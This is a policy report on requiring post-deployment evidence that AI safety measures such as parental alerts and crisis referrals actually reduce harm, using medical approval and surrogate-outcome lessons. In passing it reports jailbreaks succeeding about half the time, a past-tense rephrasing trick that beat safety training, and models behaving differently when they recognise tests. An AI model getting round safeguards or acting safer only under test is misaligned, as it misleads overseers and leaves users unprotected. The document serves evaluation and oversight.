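# Funding and requiring evidence that AI safety measures work after deployment

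## What post-deployment evidence is and why health systems pay for it

A safety measure is something a company adds to an AI product, or to the way people use it, to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or an alert sent to a parent when a teenager's chats suggest a crisis. Post-deployment evidence is what researchers learn about such a measure once people are using the product. Very little of this evidence exists. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so even a small gap between what a developer expects of a measure and what it achieves can affect many people.

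For decades, companies have released new treatments before anyone knew how well they worked in ordinary patients. Regulators and insurers have often let patients have these treatments immediately, on the condition that someone finishes the research. The same arrangement might suit AI safety measures, though AI differs from medicine in ways that would change how the condition should be written.

### What is known about safety measures in real use

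The broadest review of the field is the International AI Safety Report, a series that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and is produced with help from more than 100 experts. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited. Too few organisations report incidents or monitor their systems for outsiders to tell how much current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them.

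Three months earlier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, had reached much the same view about safety measures in particular, which they call safeguards. One reason they give is that developers build and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to study a measure under realistic conditions, while attackers keep changing their methods.

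The measures can still be useful. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues rate filters on a model's inputs and outputs as very effective at reducing accidental harm, but warn that determined attackers can get around them. In the Second Key Update, they report that people who craft inputs to make a model break its rules still succeed about half the time if they get ten tries. That figure comes from developers' own tests of models released up to mid-2025, and the rate had been falling, so it is probably out of date. The bigger limitation is that it measures only whether an attack got through, not how many people lost money or got hurt as a result.

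Developers mostly don't work out the rest from their own records. Bengio and colleagues describe an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme. Few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. Other research found that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often have no system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documents.

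By July 2026 little had changed. The scientists on the United Nations panel counted dozens of instruments that try to build ethics and human rights into AI systems, and found that these "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Their report lists evaluating such instruments as a topic for a planned brief.

### Why tests before release do not settle it

Developers test their products before release, often at great length, but the results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap.

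Part of the gap comes from the tests themselves. Many use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly by using shortcuts. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse when tested than in other settings. If a model refuses dangerous requests because it has recognised a test, its high safety score does not show that users are protected.

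Benchmark scores can mislead even when nobody has manipulated them. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models that had done well on benchmarks. These studies looked at whole models rather than particular safety measures, and an unsafe answer doesn't necessarily injure anyone, but they do show problems in use that the usual tests had missed.

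Nobody can list in advance everything users will try. Researchers got past one kind of safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A developer who had thought of that could have tested for it, but there will always be another phrasing or use that the test team didn't consider.

### Outcomes and surrogate outcomes

An outcome is the event that a study counts, such as an injury, a fraud or a crisis in which someone got no help. People care about these outcomes, but they are usually slow and awkward to count. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate outcome, an easier measurement that stands in for the harm. In medicine, blood pressure stands in for strokes, and tumour size for how long a patient will live. In AI, the most common surrogate is the share of dangerous test prompts that a model refuses.

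Bengio and colleagues give an example of what a surrogate can and can't measure. Researchers put questions related to suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three chatbots reliably refused the highest-risk questions and answered the very low-risk ones, but they diverged on those in between. This is useful to know and takes days rather than years to find out, but it doesn't show whether any person in distress is better off. Someone who gets a refusal might close the app and phone a friend, or might find the same information with a search engine, and the refusal rate would be the same in both cases.

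Alerts and monitoring raise a similar difficulty. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that monitoring mainly detects a problem and passes it on. Whether it reduces risk depends on how people respond and how soon. Suppose a developer announces that its product sent parents 10,000 alerts about their teenagers last year. The number shows that the system detected something 10,000 times. To learn whether the alerts prevented harm, a researcher would have to know what the parents did next and what would have happened to the teenagers without an alert.

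### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers distinguish between efficacy and effectiveness. Efficacy is how well a treatment works when everyone uses it as intended, usually in a carefully run trial. Effectiveness is how well it works when ordinary people use it in ordinary circumstances.

For example, fewer than 1 in 100 women who take the contraceptive pill exactly as directed become pregnant in the first year. Among women who take it as people usually do, sometimes forgetting it or running out, the figure is about 7 in 100. The pill is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how women use it. A health service that planned around the lower figure would underestimate the number of pregnancies.

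Like a drug that patients forget to take, an AI safety measure can work in tests and fail in ordinary use, often because ordinary use goes on for longer. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers evaluate many controls on model behaviour over short interactions, while the most severe harms build up gradually. They cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Across many separate chats, the model had mentioned suicide 1,275 times and given harmful advice. One case isn't enough to establish how often this happens or which measure should have caught it, but a test made of single questions would never reproduce this pattern of use. A model could pass every such test (good efficacy) and still fail to protect a user who returns every night.

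Test results and real-world results can also differ because people are part of how a measure works. In *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*, Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) concluded that the technical accuracy of AI tools for doctors and nurses is, on its own, an unreliable guide to their real-world impact. Benefits and harms depend on how clinicians interpret the output and on who checks it, so they recommend evaluating the human and the AI together. By the same reasoning, a study of parental alerts would have to include the parents.

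### Regulators, payers and the conditional yes

Hill and colleagues wrote their report for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to use. NICE's main tool is health technology assessment, a formal review of a treatment's benefits, harms and costs that informs whether a health system pays for it. Reviewers first define the treatment and the patients it is for. They then choose a comparator, the care those patients would otherwise get, and estimate how much better or worse off patients would be with the new treatment and what the change would cost. A committee weighs the results and makes a recommendation.

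A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a company may sell a product, based on whether the benefits outweigh the harms for a stated use. In principle, it doesn't consider price. A payer, such as a national health service or an insurer, decides whether to spend money on a product that is already legal to sell, when that money could buy something else. So a payer can reject a drug that the regulator has approved. For example, a trial showing that a new cancer drug shrinks tumours may be enough for approval, but the payer will still want to know whether patients live longer than they do on an older drug that costs a tenth as much.

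Regulators and payers often have to decide before the evidence is complete, and different pressures led each to accept products on the condition that more evidence would follow. For regulators, the pressure was mostly time. A trial that measures survival can take years, which patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment may not have. The AIDS epidemic made this problem impossible to ignore, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration set up accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate outcome while the company confirms the benefit. This is a form of conditional approval, in which a regulator lets a product be sold on early evidence, provided that later studies confirm its benefit.

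Payers worried more about wasting money, and about whom the trials had left out. People who enrol in trials tend to be younger and healthier than the people a health system looks after. A payer that refuses to cover a new treatment may deny its patients something good, but one that agrees may spend a lot of money on something useless. Agreeing also weakens the payer's best means of finding out whether the treatment works, because a company that is already being paid has little reason to run another study. Conditional reimbursement is meant to avoid both mistakes. The payer covers the treatment for now, provided that more evidence is collected, as the US Medicare programme has done for some treatments since 2005.

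AI policy has the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. Conditional approval lets use go ahead while someone collects the missing evidence. It doesn't remove the dilemma, and it works only if the regulator or payer is willing to withdraw the approval.

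The evidence may also go out of date faster than it does for a drug. A drug stays the same after its trial, but an AI system can change through updates to the model, its instructions or its data sources, sometimes without a new version number. Hill and colleagues call the effect on older findings evidence decay. They suggest that NICE tie each recommendation to a specific version and configuration, and name in advance the changes that would trigger a review. For systems that change often, they also propose conditional recommendations with explicit criteria for stopping. They think NICE could manage this with some piloting, but they place getting developers to specify exactly what the system is among the hardest of their proposals to carry out. That is a little worrying, since everything else depends on knowing what was tested. They write about AI in health care, but a filter on a general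 chatbot would face the same difficulty whenever the model underneath it changed.

### The product and the measure are two objects

In medicine, researchers usually test the same treatment that a company sells. If a study finds that the treatment doesn't help patients, the obvious remedy, at least on paper, is for the payer to stop paying for it or the regulator to withdraw permission, so that patients stop getting it.

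With AI, the company sells a product and researchers test a safety measure on it. If a good study finds that a chatbot's parental alerts prevent no harm, copying the medical remedy would mean switching off the alerts. That might spare some parents false alarms, but it would leave in place whatever danger the alerts were meant to reduce. A failed measure may therefore call for limits on the product, such as barring accounts for users under a certain age or removing a feature until the developer has a better safety measure.

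Safety engineers already think this way. Under the risk management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, a developer reassesses the risk after putting safety measures in place. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer should add more measures, halt the release or recall what it has already released.

Medicine has a few cases that look more like AI. Valproate is an effective epilepsy drug that can seriously harm a baby if the mother takes it during pregnancy. In 2018 the British regulator made a pregnancy prevention programme a condition of prescribing it to women who could become pregnant. The programme was a safety measure added to a product, the drug. Some women still took valproate while pregnant, and partly for that reason the regulator tightened the rules on the drug itself in January 2024. Doctors may now start a patient under 55 on it only if two specialists agree that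 no other treatment is suitable.

A study that finds no effect from a safety measure doesn't by itself justify restricting the product. The measure may not work, the harm may already have been rare, or the study may have been too small to detect a real improvement. Only the first is a reason to restrict the product, and even then the decision depends on how dangerous the product is without the measure and how much it benefits everyone else. Valproate, for example, stayed on the market because some patients have no alternative.

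A drug company needs its drug to pass because the drug is what it sells. An AI company's safety measure is separate from its product, so the company earns money from its chatbot whether or not the alerts work. Nobody buys the alerts on their own, so no payer can refuse to cover them. The company therefore loses very little from a bad result unless someone with authority over the chatbot has made its continued use depend on the study.

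## Choosing the harm to measure

Before anyone can make a chatbot's continued use depend on a study, they have to decide what the study will measure. Parental alerts, for example, are meant to prevent suicide and self-harm. For an alert to do that, the system has to recognise danger in what a real teenager types, which may look nothing like what a tester types. A parent then has to see the alert and respond usefully, and the teenager has to end up safer than they would have been otherwise.

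A study can count something at any point along this chain, but the data are harder to obtain closer to the harm.

### From test prompts to harm

| What a study can count | Example for a parental alert | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on test prompts | Whether an alert goes out when a tester poses as a suicidal 14-year-old | Anyone who opens an account, and the developer |
| Behaviour in live conversations | The share of real crises that trigger an alert | The developer |
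| What users then do | Whether the parent talks to the child or calls a doctor | Families, helplines and clinics |
| Harm | Self-harm, hospital admissions and deaths | Families, hospitals and coroners |

Test prompts are cheap and quick to run. Live conversations are better evidence, but usually only the developer can study them. Even parents can't read a teenager's chats through OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT, so a parent who never receives an alert can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the system missed something.

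The developer knows which teenagers triggered an alert but not which of them later went to hospital, and the hospital usually doesn't know what its patients had been typing or to which chatbot. To find out whether alerts prevent injuries, a researcher would have to join the developer's records with the hospital's, with the families' consent, or ask the families directly.

The middle of the chain matters because the losses at each step multiply. Suppose that 20% of teenagers in crisis have a parent linked to their account, that the system catches 80% of those crises, and that half of the parents respond in a way that helps. The alert helps only 8% of teenagers in crisis, even though the system would score 80% on a test. These numbers are invented, since the real ones aren't public. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to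 know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one. OpenAI could at least count the linked accounts. But six months earlier, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) had called families' engagement with parental controls encouraging without giving a figure.

### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

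ChatGPT for Teens is a set of protections and study tools that OpenAI switches on when users say they are 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger default protections and said it would extend its parental alerts to eating disorders.

The most detailed outside test so far is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The Institute's testers gave ChatGPT a set of prompts in July and early August, before the launch, and repeated them on the same kinds of accounts afterward. They ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half before the launch and half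 after.

The mental health part of the test used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them should be answered with a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust the standard after seeing ChatGPT's answers. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent, and recorded what each response offered.

| Share of responses to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
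|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts out of 201. Chatbots answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so this could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance, and much of it came from a few topics. On depression, the share of responses naming a hotline dropped from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm, it dropped from 88% to 77%, though the share offering any resource stayed at 88%. On substance use, the share naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58%.

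The Youth AI Safety Institute thought the safety net had weakened with the launch, and rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. But the test can't show whether the launch made teenagers safer or less safe, because no teenagers took part and so it couldn't measure whether they would seek help. A 13-year-old might be more willing to tell an aunt than to phone a stranger, in which case a response that pushes harder for a trusted adult could do more good than one with a hotline number. The hotline might matter more for a child whose danger comes from the adults at home. More referrals are not always better, either. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the experts thought none of them needed one, and the Institute worries that teenagers who see too many referrals will stop reading them.

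### The missing alerts

In a separate experiment, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested what triggers a parental alert. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and posed as four fictional teenagers. They talked openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for between less than five minutes and an hour, and none of these accounts triggered an alert. The whole assessment produced only four alerts, all from accounts on which testers had been discussing such topics for weeks. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a teenager's words are.

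When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it told the Institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The Institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and it stood by its interpretation. According to ABC News, OpenAI later told reporters that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active.

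The delay offers another possible explanation. Accounts with weeks of sensitive history had also been linked for weeks, so under either explanation alerts would reach those accounts and not the newest ones. Only new accounts linked for more than three hours can distinguish the two explanations, and the Institute doesn't say how many there were. If there were 12, the result is strong evidence against the system, because a system that catches half of all such conversations would miss 12 in a row only about once in 4,000 tries. If there were four, the evidence is much weaker, because the same system would miss all of them about once in 16 tries. Either way, a teenager whose parent has only just linked the accounts has no working alert for several hours, and OpenAI updated its help page to explain this only after reviewing the draft.

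The Institute lists other limits. It ran its two rounds one after the other, so a change in the underlying model could have caused differences that look like effects of the teen settings. This is a real possibility because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced a new flagship model on September 3, during the second round (August 25 to September 28). All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, the testers didn't try voice mode or group chats, and the Institute didn't calculate how often different raters agreed.

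OpenAI also replied that its own larger-scale data from live conversations showed ChatGPT displaying hotline resources to under-18s more often during the period of the tests (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). This could be true even if the Institute's figures are right. The total would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT once school started, if OpenAI's software identified more users as under 18, or if more teenage users were in crisis. An outsider would need to know how many conversations should have included a hotline, as well as how many did, to tell whether the protection had improved.

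Tests with simulated users are probably more useful for comparing products than for measuring protection. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026), a study by researchers from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research group FAR.AI, used a language model to play people with suicidal thoughts or plans in 960 conversations with publicly available chatbots. Companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, against 5.0 for general chatbots. A gap that large would help a parent choose between products, but it doesn't show how many people the worse products injured. The researchers also caution that a chatbot may have offered too little help even in a conversation with no harmful behaviour.

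### What developers publish

Developers also publish figures on their own safety measures. Most describe behaviour on test prompts, and a few describe live conversations.

The best-known measurements of a safety change's effect after deployment are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). After retraining ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its guidelines had dropped by 65% to 80% in live conversations. No outsider could have produced that estimate, so it was good of OpenAI to share it. But OpenAI gave only the relative change, and a 65% drop could be from 20% of responses to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. The guidelines are also OpenAI's own, and when clinicians judged whether responses were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

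The same post lets readers compare tests with real use. In test conversations about psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the drop in live conversations was 65%. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the drops were 94% in tests and about 80% in live use. For suicide and self-harm, they were 61% in tests and 65% in live use. OpenAI picks unusually hard cases for its tests, so the numbers needn't match, but someone who saw only the test scores would have overestimated two of the three improvements in live use.

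About two weeks later, the two kinds of evidence conflicted. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the new Instant model scored 0.883 on the mental health test, down from 0.944 for the previous version. Early measurements in live conversations suggested a slight improvement, but they were very uncertain because conversations involving mental health are rare and the trial groups were small, so the conflict may not be real. Still, a regulator who had seen only the test score would have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that the product was getting worse.

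OpenAI's more recent figures also come from tests. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in internal tests of difficult cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports better results than for the previous model in all six categories of its tests for under-18s, but warns against treating the scores as estimates of how often the tested behaviours happen in typical use.

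Scores also depend heavily on the kind of test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, found that its late-2025 models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In tests with longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78%. Anthropic also shows a banner with helpline details when its software detects that a user may be suicidal. It did not report how many people tap on the banner, though counting them would have been an easy step towards learning what users do next.

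In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) searched 20,000 live conversations with a mental health chatbot called Ash for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. Software flagged 800 conversations, and clinicians reviewed those that Ash's separate safety filter had missed. They confirmed a real risk in 80, and Ash had offered crisis resources anyway in all but three.

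Those three failures make up 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of the flagged ones and almost 4% of the confirmed cases that the filter missed. All three percentages are correct, and a company under pressure would be tempted to advertise the smallest. Anyone who writes a condition for a safety measure should therefore specify the denominator before the study begins.

Live conversations also include things that test writers don't anticipate. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the safety filter didn't react when the user later wrote only in the code. But even live transcripts don't show what happens to the user afterwards. Stamatis and colleagues could see that Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 conversations, but not whether anyone used them. After one of the three conversations counted as failures, the user wrote that the urge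 to self-harm had gone away. This is a single comment from someone who chose to leave feedback, but it shows that a conversation counted as a failure doesn't always end badly for the user.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that share held for the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, it would be more than a million people a week. None of the published figures measures how many of them got help.

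### How surrogates misled in medicine

Regulators of cancer drugs have relied on surrogate outcomes, such as tumour shrinkage, for decades, so researchers can check how often drugs with good early results went on to help patients live longer or better. Doctors can see on a scan within weeks or months whether a tumour has shrunk. But the tumour can grow back, and the drug's side effects can shorten the patient's life or make it worse.

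Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* reports on a 2024 study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff of cancer drugs given accelerated approval in the United States. The researchers had more than five years of follow-up for 46 approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, meaning longer survival or better quality of life, yet the regulator had converted 63% to regular approval.

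More drugs passed than had shown a benefit, often because the regulator accepted a second surrogate in place of the first. Of the conversions in the study, 40% were based on longer survival and 44% on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. A drug can delay tumour growth without helping anyone live longer. The regulator also converted one drug even though its confirmatory trial had failed.

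Some of the 57% without a proven benefit may still help patients, since some confirmatory trials are late and others may be too small to detect an improvement. Surrogates can also predict benefit very well. The drug industry's trade group defends accelerated approval partly by pointing to HIV, where drugs that suppressed the virus in patients' blood did keep them alive. But nobody could tell from the surrogate alone which cancer drugs would also benefit patients.

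The pattern extends beyond cancer. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) describes a follow-up study of 50 accelerated approvals for other diseases. Nineteen had become regular approvals, ten of them based on surrogates, and seven products used the same measure that had supported their early approval. Repeating a measurement can confirm that a drug still changes the surrogate, but it can't show that the change helps patients. An AI company would make the same mistake if it responded to doubts about whether refusals reduce harm by publishing a higher refusal rate.

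### Tests for accepting a surrogate

A surrogate can correlate with an outcome and still not show whether an intervention improves that outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients who had more of them were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients taking either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo (63 of 755 versus 26 of 743, over about ten months).

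In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test that rules out such cases. A surrogate should capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once researchers know how the surrogate changed, they can't predict a patient's outcome any better by also knowing which treatment the patient had. Few surrogates meet this standard, but it is useful because it prompts researchers to look for ways a safety measure could help or hurt people without changing the surrogate.

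Parental alerts can leave teenagers less safe in several ways. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's fictional teenagers is a 14-year-old whose mother has died and who lives with an abusive father. A test that counts every alert as a success would count one sent to her father, even though it might put her in more danger. Other teenagers may write less openly once they know about the alerts, switch to another chatbot or unlink their account, which OpenAI lets them do at any time. The alert system could then score just as well on test prompts while protecting fewer people.

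A more practical test uses several studies. Researchers measure how much the treatment in each study changed the surrogate and the outcome, then check whether bigger changes in one go with bigger changes in the other. Comparing individual users rather than treatments would mislead, because the teenagers who see the most hotline numbers are probably the ones in most distress, so they may harm themselves more often than others even if seeing the numbers helps them. There don't yet seem to be enough studies of chatbot safety measures to run this test, but a funder could start to fix that by requiring early studies to record both a surrogate and an outcome.

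Even a surrogate that passes can stop working. One that predicts survival in one cancer may not predict it in another, and a test score that tracked harm for one chatbot may not track it for its successor. With AI, developers can also train a model to do what the test rewards. A chatbot that added a hotline number to every message would name a hotline in every crisis but might not help anyone. Testers can make the test harder to game by keeping their prompts secret and including some that need no referral, as the Institute did.

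For parental alerts, a sensible outcome to measure might be the share of crises in which a teenager got no help from another person within a week. Going without help is far more common than death, so a study has a better chance of detecting a change. Researchers could ask teenagers and their families about it, and a developer couldn't improve the result just by making its chatbot show a phone number.

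## Choosing a study that can detect a change

Suppose a developer starts sending alerts to parents in May. The share of teenagers in crisis who get no help from another person within a week falls from 40% in April to 30% in July. The alerts may have worked, but exams also ended in June, and the developer may have replaced the chatbot's underlying model. To measure the effect of the alerts, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without them. Study designs differ mainly in how they produce that estimate.

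### Random rollout with a holdback group

In a random rollout, the developer's software randomly picks which users get the new measure. The rest, called the holdback group, go without it for a while. Researchers count the same outcome in both groups over the same weeks. Exams, news and model changes should affect both groups about equally, so if one group does clearly better, the measure is very probably the reason.

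This design depends heavily on the developer, which has to assign users to groups, keep the assignments fixed and let someone count what happens to people outside the app. Running the measure silently in the holdback group also helps. If the software records when it would have sent an alert, researchers can compare teenagers whose parents were alerted to a crisis with teenagers whose parents would have been.

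Technology companies constantly run randomised tests, mostly to see whether a change makes people use a product more. But no developer seems to have published one that tested a safety measure in a live AI product and counted harm to users.

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised field test in which a chatbot was the safety measure rather than the product. They recruited 893 people who had recently posted toxic comments on the discussion site Reddit, and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of five chatbots that tried to make them reflect on their behaviour. Over the following month, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control group on any measure of behaviour. Someone who had read only the transcripts would probably have recommended the chatbots, because with the later ones, 34%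 of the conversations in which people replied showed signs of self-reflection.

The chatbots could still have had an effect that the study missed. If 30% of people would otherwise have offended again, a study with two groups of about 450 could reliably detect a fall to 22%, but not to 27%. Foote and colleagues had to split their participants among more than two groups. They also suspect that the people who had good conversations rarely posted toxic comments anyway, which would leave little room for improvement.

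### Rollouts by region and before-and-after comparisons

A developer that won't randomise users can still launch a measure in some countries before others. Suppose the share of crises in which people get no help falls by 10 percentage points in countries with alerts and by 4 points in countries without them yet. The estimated effect of the alerts is a 6-point reduction. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries without the alerts.

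*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this method on Change.org, a petition website that gave an AI writing tool to people in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before people in Australia got it. The tool changed what people wrote but not how their petitions fared. The researchers included everyone who had access in the comparison, whether or not they used the tool, which was a good choice because people who choose to use a tool usually differ from those who don't.

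The developer has to provide only the launch dates and some way of counting outcomes by region. If a measure had a very large effect, an outsider might detect it in public hospital statistics. But regions differ in ways that can affect the results. Australian schools take their long summer break in December and January, so a study that compared teenagers in Australia and the United States over those months would partly measure the effect of the school holidays. Four countries also provide only four cases, however many people live in them, and one well-publicised suicide in one of them could distort the result.

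A before-and-after comparison can use a control group that never gets the measure. If a developer introduces alerts for under-18s, researchers could compare how outcomes change among 17-year-olds and among 18-year-olds, who get the same model updates but no alerts. The developer would have to supply outcomes by age, and the comparison would be misleading if something else affected only one age group, such as starting university.

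A before-and-after study without a control group is hard to interpret. This was one difficulty with the comparison of ChatGPT before and after the launch of its teen version, and *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) had it too. The researchers built a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a second AI model, which checks for problems such as overconfidence or flattery. The extension recorded its warnings for a week without showing them to the 45 users, and showed the warnings the next week.

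Almost all users (44 of 45) said the warnings had made them more aware of possible harms. But they challenged or checked the chatbot's answer after 10.8% of visible warnings and 8.7% of hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week. Perhaps they were relying on the extension to catch mistakes, since one user felt more comfortable trusting answers it hadn't flagged. Or perhaps they asked about different things that week. The study had no control group, so there is no way to tell.

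A larger study can have the same problem. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* compared two successive versions of a chatbot from the meditation company Headspace across 393,969 members. About 51% of members using the second version completed two sessions within a week, up from 29% with the first. Members who arrived later may have differed from the earlier ones, and a user who keeps coming back to a chatbot isn't necessarily safer.

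### Registries and outside testers

A registry is an ongoing record of every case of some kind, such as every hip replacement in a country. Registries are good for catching problems that nobody set out to study. In 2007 Australia's joint replacement registry showed that surgeons had to replace one metal hip implant, the ASR, unusually often, and in 2010 the manufacturer recalled it worldwide.

A registry for AI might record every young person whom a hospital treats for self-harm, along with any chatbot they had been using. Developers would have to supply the denominator, the number of users with and without each safety measure. Even then, parents who link their accounts are probably more attentive than those who don't, so their children might do better even if the alerts were useless. Reports may also rise after a news story without any rise in harm. Another obstacle is that developers and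 hospitals hold separate records. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that such divisions may limit the monitoring of health AI. Most of these researchers work for Google, which itself holds a good share of such records.

Outside testers, such as the Youth AI Safety Institute, need only an account, and they can publish findings a company would rather keep quiet. But their results depend on the users they invent. In Liao and colleagues' simulated crisis conversations, general chatbots averaged 6.8 harmful behaviours per conversation when the user was an elderly widow with suicidal thoughts, and 2.5 when the user was a young man with suicidal thoughts. Some testers also have interests of their own. For example, Meta's contractors reportedly used fake teenage accounts to test its rivals' chatbots (Ticong, 2026, *Meta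 Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*).

An outside body can also recruit real people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 people. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but the conversations had no lasting effect on their well-being compared with a control group. Such a trial gives better evidence about people than a simulation can. Still, the Institute couldn't switch protections on and off for ChatGPT's ordinary users, and the trial was too small to detect rare harms. If a harm affects 10 people in 10,000, a group of 2,302 would contain about two cases.

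### How many users a study needs

To plan a study, researchers choose the smallest improvement worth detecting and work out how many users they need to see it. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of users in each group, p₁ is the share who suffer the harm without the measure, and p₂ is the share who suffer it with the measure. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless measure would produce a "significant" difference in 5% of studies. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the study has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

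Suppose a harm strikes 10 users in 10,000 and the measure cuts this to 8. Then p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0008. The first part of the formula is 7.85, the part in square brackets is 0.0017984 and the divisor is 0.00000004, so n is about 353,000.

The number is so large because the study needs enough events to distinguish the measure's effect from chance. A group of 353,000 people would have about 353 events without the measure and 282 with it, a difference of 71. If the measure did nothing, the two counts would still typically differ by about 25 by chance. A difference of 71 is nearly three times that, so researchers would usually notice it. A smaller study would have fewer events, and chance variation would hide the improvement. If the harm is 100 times rarer, the study still needs roughly the same number of events, so it needs 100 times as many people.

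| What the study counts | Without the measure | With the measure | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected crises in which a teenager gets no help within a week | 40% | 30% | About 350 |
| A harm that strikes 10 in 10,000 users | 10 per 10,000 | 8 per 10,000 | About 353,000 |
| The same harm, with half the improvement | 10 per 10,000 | 9 per 10,000 | About 1.5 million |
| A harm 100 times rarer | 0.1 per 10,000 | 0.08 per 10,000 | About 35 million |

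The study in the first row, which enrols teenagers when the software detects a crisis, needs about a thousandth as many people as the study in the second row because it counts a common outcome among people at high risk. The first row's percentages are invented, and the study would miss every crisis that the software failed to detect. But a university could follow up 700 families, while only a few companies have 70 million users to divide into two groups.

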